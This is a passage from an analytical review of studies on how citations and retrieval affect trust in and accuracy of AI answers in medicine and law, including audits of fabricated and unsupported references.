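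Much of the gap is therefore probably due to chance differences between the groups. Some people give high ratings to everything, and the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes the results, including the 0.39, look more precise than they are. If it made little difference whether links were random or relevant, it is fairer to combine the two kinds. Cited answers then averaged 0.4 points more than uncited ones, although participants had not looked at the addresses behind nine in ten of them. This supports the second view better than the comparison Ding and colleagues emphasise, but it is still one imprecise result.

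### Why the result on checking is only a correlation

Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but the data don't show that checking lowered the ratings. Ding and colleagues imply that it did when their summary describes a decrease in trust when people checked citations. According to the theory they borrow from Baier, people check because they already have doubts. An answer that contradicts something a participant remembers could also lead them both to look at the source and to give a low rating, regardless of what they find there. Checking probably does lower trust when the link turns out to be irrelevant, but the study can't separate this effect from the other explanations because participants chose which answers to check.

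One part of the experiment counts against the idea that checking lowers trust. The number of citations was random, and 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw only one. If checking reduced trust, the five-citation group should have given lower ratings, but its ratings were slightly higher. This is only weak evidence, because the extra citations may have raised trust in some other way. "Checking" also meant only moving the mouse over a number, which is easier to do by accident when there are five. A proper test would tell a random half of the readers to open the sources and compare their trust with that of the other half.

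### Bad links in search answers

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. They all read the same nine answers, written by Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, another group of 785 saw them with links, and the rest saw other variations. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

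Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since randomly reshuffling the group assignments produced one at least as large only 3 per cent of the time. Coloured highlighting that showed the search engine's confidence level for its statements lowered trust by 0.16 points.

To test whether the quality of the links mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the answers with one link replaced in each. The new link was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. People in the group with links saw a random mixture of the two versions and trusted the altered answers only 0.02 points less, which was not a significant difference. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid. But they changed only one link per answer and did not test answers in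 which every link was bad, so they found only that readers either didn't notice one bad link or didn't mind it.

Li and Aral's materials accidentally included a wrong answer, and readers trusted it more when it came with links. Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation included policies for the opposite problem, falling prices, and cited an article whose title, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", shows the mistake. Inflation was one of only three subjects, out of nine, on which links significantly raised trust. Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because it had no valid version. The answer on vaccines was also wrong in one detail, but links had no significant effect on trust in it.

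In the experiment, people who had links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who didn't, which doesn't support the idea that links make readers less careful. They spent the most time on the first answer they read, but even there a bad link made no detectable difference to their trust.

### Accurate links under wrong answers

The best evidence against the second view comes from the controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues. Each participant answered eight questions from National Geographic children's books of odd facts, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. The earlier comparison of answers with and without sources covered only answers without an explanation. Chatbots usually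 include explanations, so the results for answers with explanations matter more in practice.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Overreliance (agreed with Theta's wrong answer) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
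| Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

People were more accurate with sources in every comparison, whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources also reduced overreliance, by 10 points without an explanation and by about 6 with one. Explanations, by contrast, raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, overreliance was almost as high as when it had neither.

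Theta was right only half the time, much less often than a current model. Sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, 52.6 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for sources with an explanation. If participants did as well on right answers and on wrong answers from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would get 74.2 per cent right with sources and an explanation, and 69.2 per cent with sources alone. Adding sources to explained answers would raise overall accuracy by about two points.

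Participants' confidence offers the second view some support. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answer by half a point, although only 31.8 per cent of those final answers were correct. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, as chatbot replies normally do, links raised confidence by only 0.14 points.

Participants also noticed some problems in the text itself. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, then gave population figures that work out at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

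The links in this experiment came from the AI search engine Perplexity and were unusually good. When Theta was wrong, the linked pages often contradicted it, and 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta for this reason. A wrong answer at work may come with worse links. If the architect's model had used another state's rain-barrel rule, the linked page would agree with the answer and both would be wrong for Denver. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links could make an answer merely look more trustworthy.

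### Source labels that nobody could open

In an experiment that Warren and colleagues published in October 2026, 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot showed either nothing below the answer, a row of source icons, or one of three displays of the chatbot's confidence. A fifth display combined the icons with a sentence in the answer about how widely accepted it was. Participants couldn't click on the icons, so the experiment comes close to testing the effect of seeing sources on its own.

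The effects were small. Source icons produced the second-highest trust, 0.16 standard deviations higher than a confidence percentage but not significantly higher than no label. Participants' ratings of the answer's accuracy did not differ significantly between any two displays. Trust changed by almost two standard deviations once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, and the differences between displays disappeared. People trusted the medical answer less than the gardening one, whichever label it had.

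This counts against a large effect from merely seeing sources, although the test was weak. Participants rated a single picture and had no decision to make, and some may have overlooked the icons. Participants also judged the answers poorly, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63 before they learned which were right.

Links affected people's confidence more in Kim and colleagues' experiment than they affected trust in the other three, perhaps because of how the studies were designed. Kim and colleagues showed every participant answers both with and without links, so a missing link stood out, and one participant called it "a red flag". In the other experiments, people saw either links or no links throughout, or saw only one answer, and may not have thought about what was missing. A practitioner who moves between a tool that cites sources and one that doesn't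 is more like Kim and colleagues' participants.

### What the results imply for professionals

The main objection to applying these four experiments to professional work is that the participants were mostly lay people, and the questions were about trivia, public affairs, houseplants or whatever came to mind. Someone who knows nothing about labetalol can judge an answer by little except how it looks, but a cardiologist would probably see that a starting dose of 500 mg is too high, with or without icons below it. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that their findings may not hold for people who know enough to engage with an answer's content.

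Li and Aral's results on education seem to support this objection. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. About two-thirds of the participants had at least a two-year degree, so the gain for graduates must have been smaller than the average of 0.09 points. But these results don't show that professionals are immune. People with degrees are still lay readers outside their own subject, as an engineer is when reading about gun control. Graduates also trusted the AI answers more to begin with, so links may have had less room to raise their trust. And professional training might make links more persuasive. The sustainability specialists who rated SpheriCity's answers had learned to expect a citation for every claim, and people with that habit may be quicker to accept an answer that has one.

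No published study seems to have tested this directly by giving professionals the same answers from their own field with and without citations, or with good and bad ones, and measuring the difference in trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares physicians' trust in versions of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools, but the two versions differ in much more than their citations. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* reports that physicians' satisfaction with answers did not correlate with the quality of the citations, which is consistent with the view that citations raise trust whether or not they deserve it.

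The closest evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After giving a first answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval-based system, with its sources, and judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. The physician could then change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

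The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | No source judged supportive | At least one source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted CORA's right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician was right and gave way when CORA was wrong | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 26 points | 12 points |

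Physicians were much more willing to change their minds when they thought a source supported CORA, whether CORA was right or wrong. The gap between how often they changed their minds when it was right and when it was wrong shrank by more than half, much as in the invented example of the 100 answers. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the second row, where resistance to wrong answers fell from 92 to 35 per cent.

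Still, deferring to CORA was often sensible. When a source seemed to support CORA in these disagreements, it was right in 84 per cent of cases, and the physicians followed it in 75 per cent. When no source seemed to support it, CORA was right in 67 per cent of cases, but the physicians followed it in only 25 per cent, so they were arguably too reluctant to defer. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was also right more often when a majority saw support (92.9 per cent) than when they did not (65.8 per cent).

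Even so, the study can't show that citations caused the physicians to give way. Every answer came with sources, and the researchers recorded what the physicians thought of the sources but didn't vary them. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge support separately from correctness, but someone who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it. A physician who was unsure of their first answer might also have given way without any source. And the fall in resistance rests on only 48 cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to show different physicians the same wrong answer with a passage that seems to support it, with an irrelevant passage, and with none.

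## The case that a stronger general model matters more than domain grounding

The third view is that the strength of the model matters more than the sources it cites. Supporters of the first two views disagree about whether citations deserve the trust people place in them, but both groups treat the sources as decisive. On this view, a model that knows the field, understands the question and notices what the practitioner left out will give a good answer with few documents or none, while a weak model will misuse even excellent sources. If so, the Denver architect should ask the strongest general-purpose model she can get, even if a rival product pairs an older model with every water statute in Colorado.

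In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT says that general models "often outperform smaller bespoke models" once they are large enough to take in a specialty's text and data.

### How retrieval can make an answer worse

An irrelevant passage can misdirect an answer, as the report on Athens, Georgia, did in SpheriCity. An incomplete passage can be worse, because a model may treat the absence of information as evidence, as Leung and colleagues' system did with the company's fundraising.

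Retrieval can also displace what the model learned in training. Suppose the architect's model learned the four-dwelling limit, but its search returns a gardening page that mentions only the two barrels. If the model follows an instruction to answer from the retrieved pages, it will leave out the one fact she needs. Even when every passage is sound, an answer that combines eight of them may read like notes on the literature when the reader wanted a recommendation.

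Whether retrieval helps on balance depends on how good the model was to begin with. Let *m* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without documents, *r* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. Retrieval then changes accuracy by

*r*(1 − *m*) − *sm*.

The table works this out for 100 questions, with invented values of 50 per cent for *r* and 5 per cent for *s*.

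| Right without retrieval | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 3 | 77 |
| 80 | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 92.75 |

The same search system adds 17 right answers to a mediocre model's score but removes about two from a strong model's. The third view, in its simplest form, is that as models improve, they have fewer errors for documents to correct and more right answers for bad documents to spoil.

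But *r* and *s* probably change as models improve. A stronger model should be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, which would lower *s*. Its remaining errors are also likely to concern recent changes and obscure rules, which a document can supply, so *r* may rise. If retrieval corrects 70 per cent of the strong model's errors and spoils only 1 per cent of its right answers, it adds about 2.5 right answers per hundred. Retrieval can still make a strong model less accurate, but finding out whether it does requires measuring *r* and *s* for that model.

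### General models ahead on a hospital's questions

The most discussed evidence for the third view is *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. It compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The latter comes from the publisher of a reference work that many doctors use. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that his team wanted to test companies' claim that retrieval from good medical content makes their tools better.

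The team used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with marking criteria. The remaining 100 were questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its private version of GPT during their work. The general-purpose models beat both specialised tools on all three sets.

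The strongest evidence comes from the 100 real questions. Three physicians rated each answer, from a group of twelve in the US, without knowing which system had written it. They scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted raters' comments on low scores by type, and the table shows some of those counts beside the average ratings. It includes Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, which the team added as a free alternative.

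| System | Average rating (1–4) | Comments on factual errors | Comments on safety-critical omissions | Comments on disorganised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The six systems differed most in clarity and least in correctness. OpenEvidence had the lowest average clarity score, 2.84, although its answers were about as correct as the others. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". That fits the worry about badly integrated passages, but nobody outside the company knows how OpenEvidence assembles its answers, and different formatting instructions might fix the problem.

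Raters' comments suggest that OpenEvidence's answers had problems beyond style. They complained twelve times that it had omitted something important for safety, and made that complaint at most four times about any of the three general-purpose models. These counts are only weak evidence, because commenting was optional and the team devised the categories afterwards. When raters had to judge whether each answer was harmful or contained fabricated information, the systems did not differ significantly.

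All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the specialised tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. UpToDate declined to answer 19 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for most of the others. A refusal is unlikely to score well for completeness, even if a doctor might prefer it to a guess.

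Google's result supports the third view more than it first appears to. AI Overview is a general tool that draws on retrieved pages, and it scored about the same as OpenEvidence. It probably runs on a lighter model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it has to answer quickly at the top of a search page. If so, scores in this study differed mainly between strong and weak models, and specialisation made little difference.

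Still, Vishwanath and colleagues gave the general-purpose models access to search tools throughout, so the study does not compare a model with sources to a model without them. Their results count against the idea that a medical answer needs documents selected by a medical publisher, but they don't show that documents are unimportant. They also did not assess the quality of the citations, which separate audits such as *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) have begun to examine.

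### A specialised tool ahead on its own users' questions

Later the same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence in one week of June, such as how soon after delivery to recheck a patient with prediabetes. They compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on. The raters were 149 practising US physicians, each given questions from their own specialty.

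A rater read two unlabelled answers side by side and said which was better, and by how much, or called them equal. The main measure was the win difference:

(wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons.

The win difference runs from −100 per cent, for a system that always loses, to 100 per cent, for one that always wins. On accuracy, for example, raters preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0 per cent of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7 per cent, and called the two equal in the other 40.3 per cent, which gives OpenEvidence a win difference of about 30 points. Feng and colleagues then averaged each system's results against its three opponents.

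Raters favored OpenEvidence on all five questions they answered. Two-thirds of the raters, chosen at random, saw only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw the citations.

| What raters compared | OpenEvidence's win difference, text only | With citations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 59.3 |
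| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 59.7 |

A win difference shows how often raters preferred a system, but gives little indication of how much better it was. When Feng and colleagues counted only the answers that raters called "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points. The measure is also relative. The four systems' scores on any question add up to zero, so one weak system raises the others' scores. Here, that system was GPT-5.5, which scored −21.1 on accuracy, while Claude and Gemini scored close to zero. But OpenEvidence also led Claude and Gemini in head-to-head comparisons, so its lead doesn't depend on GPT-5.5.

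Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor results. The model gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 35.9 points when its answer was longer and by 17.2 points when it was shorter. Length alone doesn't make an answer more accurate, so raters were probably counting some thoroughness as accuracy.

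### Judging sources that are not on the screen

OpenEvidence's largest lead among the raters who saw no citations was on the quality of its sources. This is strange, because they could judge which answer rested on "more authoritative source material" only from its wording.

Some of the wording contained clues to the sources. Feng and colleagues print an example of the rating screen, about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, in which both answers name the professional society whose guidelines they follow. A specialist may also recognise a recommendation as the current guideline without being told its source, in which case the rating measures whether the content matches what the field's authorities say. Or raters who liked an answer may have assumed it had good sources. That assumption can't explain the whole lead, which was 14 points larger than the lead on accuracy, but the scores are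 compatible with any mixture of the three explanations.

None of these shows whether the cited sources support the answer. An answer can name the right society but attribute to it something that isn't in the guideline. Raters took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers, and a rater working at that pace would have had little chance to notice such an error. The 38.8 points are best read as evidence that specialists thought OpenEvidence's answers sounded better grounded.

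The ratings of how easy answers were to verify are even less reliable. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 23 and 38 per cent for most questions but 9 per cent for ease of verification. They barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify. The paper also reports that raters agreed about three-quarters of the time, but it counts two ratings as agreeing if they fall within one step of each other on a five-step scale, which often happens by chance.

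The average is still meaningful despite low agreement, because individual noise tends to cancel out over hundreds of ratings. But low agreement suggests that the raters had different things in mind. One physician might take "easier to verify" to mean that the answer named a guideline, while another might take it to mean that the answer was short enough to check against memory.

The effect of showing citations bears on the second view. Both groups of raters read the same answers, but in the group that also saw citations, OpenEvidence's lead was about 21 points larger on completeness and 11 points larger on accuracy. Feng and colleagues assigned the groups at random, which makes this closer to an experiment on professionals than the dermatology study was. But it measured preferences between systems rather than trust, and every system had citations to show. The result therefore suggests that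 OpenEvidence's citations impressed physicians more than its rivals' did, and that this affected how they judged the text. Some raters may also have recognised the system from its citations, and because of this risk Feng and colleagues treated the text-only ratings as primary.

### Why the two studies disagree

Each study's winner was the kind of tool from which its questions came.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
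|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, put to a hospital's private GPT | 620, put to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians, with no reported matching to specialty | 149 physicians, matched to specialty |
| Method of rating | Scored each answer alone | Chose between two answers |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence | February 2026, through its website | June 2026, through a direct software connection |
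| OpenEvidence's part in the study | None | Supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters |

Doctors may take different questions to different tools, using GPT to draft a letter or talk through a puzzling case and OpenEvidence to look up the evidence on a drug. Each tool's makers have also had good reason to tune it to the questions its users ask. Oermann told Palmer that the hospital's questions were short, while those in Feng's study were far longer. But the 20 randomly sampled questions printed in Feng's study are single sentences, one of which reads "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease", so length is unlikely to be the main difference.

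The source of the questions can't fully explain the difference in results, because both teams also used HealthBench. Feng and colleagues gave physicians 187 HealthBench questions, and the physicians preferred OpenEvidence there too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues used a panel of AI models to mark the HealthBench answers and found the general-purpose models ahead. The use of AI markers doesn't seem to explain the difference either. When Feng and colleagues had three general-purpose models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, although GPT-5.5 showed a noticeable bias toward its own answers.

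The marking scheme and the age of the answers remain as possible explanations. HealthBench marks answers against a fixed list of criteria, so an answer can lose points for omitting something a doctor wouldn't need. Vishwanath and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers in September 2025, nine months before Feng's team collected theirs, and compared them with general-purpose models from February 2026. Both teams tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which allows a rough check. It beat OpenEvidence in the hospital study and lost to it in the other, so newer general-purpose models can't explain that reversal. Either OpenEvidence had improved, or the result changed because the questions, raters and method differed.

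OpenEvidence attacked the hospital study as soon as it appeared, arguing that general-purpose models had seen the public test questions and their answers in training. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that the company also complained that one of its HealthBench answers had scored 20 per cent lower for lacking a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, objected that AI markers "tend to reward family resemblance". The journal's reviewers had raised much the same points. In the original design, an OpenAI model marked OpenAI's own test, which one reviewer calls an "unavoidable epistemic circularity" in the published *Peer Review File*.

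Vishwanath and colleagues added the hospital's 100 questions to the study in response to those peer reviews. OpenEvidence presented this as a weakness, but peer review is meant to prompt such additions, and the questions had never been public. Vishwanath and colleagues accepted that the physicians' ratings should count as the main evidence and the HealthBench scores as supplementary. UpToDate's complaint that outsiders can't reproduce the sample is harder to answer, because the team published only some of the questions. Feng and colleagues released all of theirs, with the answers and ratings.

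Reviewers also objected that the team had typed questions into the specialised tools' websites but reached the general-purpose models through direct connections, which can produce different answers. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the specialised tools offered no such connection. They declined a reviewer's suggestion to equalise the length or format of the answers, arguing that both are part of what a doctor gets from a product. That is a fair way to compare products, but it makes the study less informative about which system has better knowledge.

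OpenEvidence's most serious accusation was about the researchers' motive. Spichak reports that, according to the company, they had asked for access to its software for a medical AI of their own, it had refused, and the paper "coincidentally appeared" afterwards. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require.

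OpenEvidence has a more obvious interest in the other study. It approached Feng's team three days after the hospital paper came out, and the preprint followed in less than two weeks. None of the authors works for the company, and Feng followed a plan fixed in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But the company emailed 12,000 physicians and only 149 (1.2 per cent) completed the survey. About half of these had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the rest, so existing customers account for only part of it.

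In June, OpenEvidence criticised public tests, including MedQA. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that in September the company announced a score of 100 per cent on MedQA. It released three new models for clinicians at the same time, so neither study describes the product that doctors now use.

### Counting harmful omissions

A third comparison also favours the specialised tools, and it relies less on general impressions of an answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded July 2026) began with 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians changed details in these cases to make 1,000 variants. For each case, specialists listed the actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, and rated how much good or harm each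 would do. A system makes a severe error if it recommends an action that could cause severe harm or leaves out one whose absence could.

Four specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, made a severe error in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 per cent for 20 general-purpose and medical models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Changing clinically irrelevant details of a case made every system perform worse, but the specialised tools' performance fell less.

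More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, so a general-purpose model typically failed by giving a sensible plan with something missing. Such gaps are the hardest failures to notice in a plausible answer without citations. When Wu and colleagues added a worked example that encouraged complete recommendations, the general-purpose models improved and the specialised tools got worse, although the specialised tools stayed ahead. Some of the general-purpose models' omissions evidently came from how they were instructed, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

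The study also supports the complaint about websites. Every product that Wu and colleagues tested both by hand and through a direct connection scored lower by hand. The tests took place some weeks apart, so the products may have changed in between. Still, this is a reason to think that Vishwanath and colleagues underrated the specialised tools.

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, also objected to this study, in which a rival, Doximity Ask, scored highest. In *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026), he said that a rigorous study would not let an AI with perfect memory ask for a retest, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the work. Wu and colleagues had kept some cases private to guard against memorisation. They also deliberately trained two models on the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private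 ones. None of the systems under test showed that pattern. The differences among the four specialised tools were not significant.

These results weaken the claim that a strong general-purpose model makes specialised tools unnecessary in medicine, but they do less to weaken the claim that the model matters more than its sources. Each specialised tool combines a language model, a search system, documents and instructions, and its maker rarely discloses these parts. OpenEvidence might have done better because of its journals, or because its engineers told a strong model to list every precaution. The orthodontic comparison had the same problem, since AlimGPT and its rivals ran on different models. To separate the effects of the parts, researchers would have to give one model the same questions with no documents, with the open web and with a selected medical library, while keeping everything else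 the same.

### Research and reasoning in law

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with reasoning in a trial of 127 law students at two American universities. The students completed six legal tasks, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. The trial randomly assigned them to work with Vincent AI, a specialised tool that retrieves legal sources; OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose model that reasons at length before it answers; or no AI.

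Both tools raised the quality of the students' work and made them more productive on five of the six tasks. Productivity rose by about 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent and 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview. The general-purpose model, o1-preview, deepened the students' legal analysis, as the third view would predict. But it also introduced invented material into their work, while students using Vincent produced about as many inventions as students with no AI. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining the two tools' methods.

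General-purpose models have since gained web search, which removes part of that contrast. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a report on legal research comparing ChatGPT, using web search, to three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. On about 200 questions, ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised products, at around 80 per cent. It scored about six points lower on authoritativeness, which covers whether valid and relevant legal sources support an answer. The largest legal publishers did not take part, so the comparison leaves out the products with the biggest private collections of case law.

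Six points of authoritativeness may matter more to a lawyer than to a client who only wants to know the rule. The lawyer has to cite something in court, and if a correct statement of the law comes with a weak source, the lawyer still has to do the research. A model can therefore match a specialised tool on accuracy and still be less useful when the lawyer needs an authority to cite.

Some practitioners already divide their questions this way. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author on the study of harmful omissions, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose". For a second opinion on a difficult case, he rewrites the question for a general-purpose model.

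## Whether the cited sources exist and support the answer

A doctor looking up a dose, or a lawyer who needs an authority to cite, depends on the source as well as the answer. Before a citation can justify any trust, it has to pass four tests:

1. The source exists.
2. The answer describes it correctly, including who wrote it and what kind of document it is.
3. The source supports the claim.
4. The source is current and applies to the case at hand.

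The Denver architect's link passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because the statute doesn't cover her client's twelve flats.

Each test takes more work than the one before it. Software can check that a link opens, but judging whether the source supports the answer requires reading it, and judging whether it applies also requires knowing the facts of the case. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, makes a similar distinction and notes that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists.

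### Sources that don't exist

When models wrote references from memory, they made many of them up. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, a chat tool built on GPT-4 gave 162 references in a sample of its answers to medical questions, and the research team could confirm that 60 existed. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that models without web access gave working URLs only 40 to 70 per cent of the time, whereas a version of GPT-4 with a search engine did not invent URLs.

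Medical AI tools that search for sources now rarely fabricate references. Lotan and colleagues gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts from five specialties and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not apply the third test, whether the references supported the answers.

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found nearly the same with general-purpose models. Jeong gave GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 access to biomedical databases and asked them open research questions. About 35 (0.7 per cent) of the 4,863 identifiers they cited did not exist. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other two. About 15 per cent of its identifiers were false, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it had supplied from training.

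Jeong's first count of fabrications was more than ten times too high because the software recorded papers as missing when the databases temporarily refused requests. Other audits that count dead links as fabrications could overcount for the same reason.

AI tools can also attribute an invented passage to a real document. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Westlaw's AI research tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules. The paragraph supposedly made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late claim. The rules themselves are real, so checking only that the cited document exists would not have caught the error.

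### Sources that the answer misdescribes

Magesh and colleagues also asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a working link, probably because the plaintiff's name resembled the judge's. But Judge Brinkema had written the opinion, and hardly anyone had cited it since.

Names and dates are fairly easy to check against a database, and Lotan and colleagues found attribution errors in only three abstracts. A source's authority is harder to check. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, point out that an answer can present a dissent or a trial court's ruling as binding on other courts. In one of Magesh's examples, Westlaw's tool reported that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal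 law, which no state court can do. A tenant looking up their rights might miss an error that a lawyer would spot at once.

It can be hard to tell whether a citation misdescribes a source that supports the claim or points to one that does not. One model in Jeong's study wrote that a vaccine had remained about 91 per cent effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to an eye study that does not mention a vaccine. Jeong counts this as a failure of support. It could equally be counted as a correct source with the wrong identifier, since a reader who searched for the trial by name would find the evidence.

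### Support in medical answers

Most audits of support split an answer into separate statements and compare each with its source. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system that did this for seven models and 800 medical questions. Between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers contained something that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

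Jeong's June 2026 audit used newer models than GPT-4o. One model judged that 15.9 per cent of the real citations did not support the claim, 46.7 per cent partly supported it, and only 37.4 per cent fully supported it. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that 10.6 per cent of the same citations did not support the claim.

These figures are uncertain because no medical expert has checked them. The judges read only titles and abstracts, although a smaller check against full papers gave almost the same rate. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did. The questions also have no settled answer, so papers that directly support a claim may be harder to find than for a routine treatment question.

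Jeong also had a language model write reference answers for the benchmark. Nearly all of their citations led to real papers, but about 74 per cent of those papers did not support the claims they were cited for. Checking only whether the papers existed would have missed these errors.

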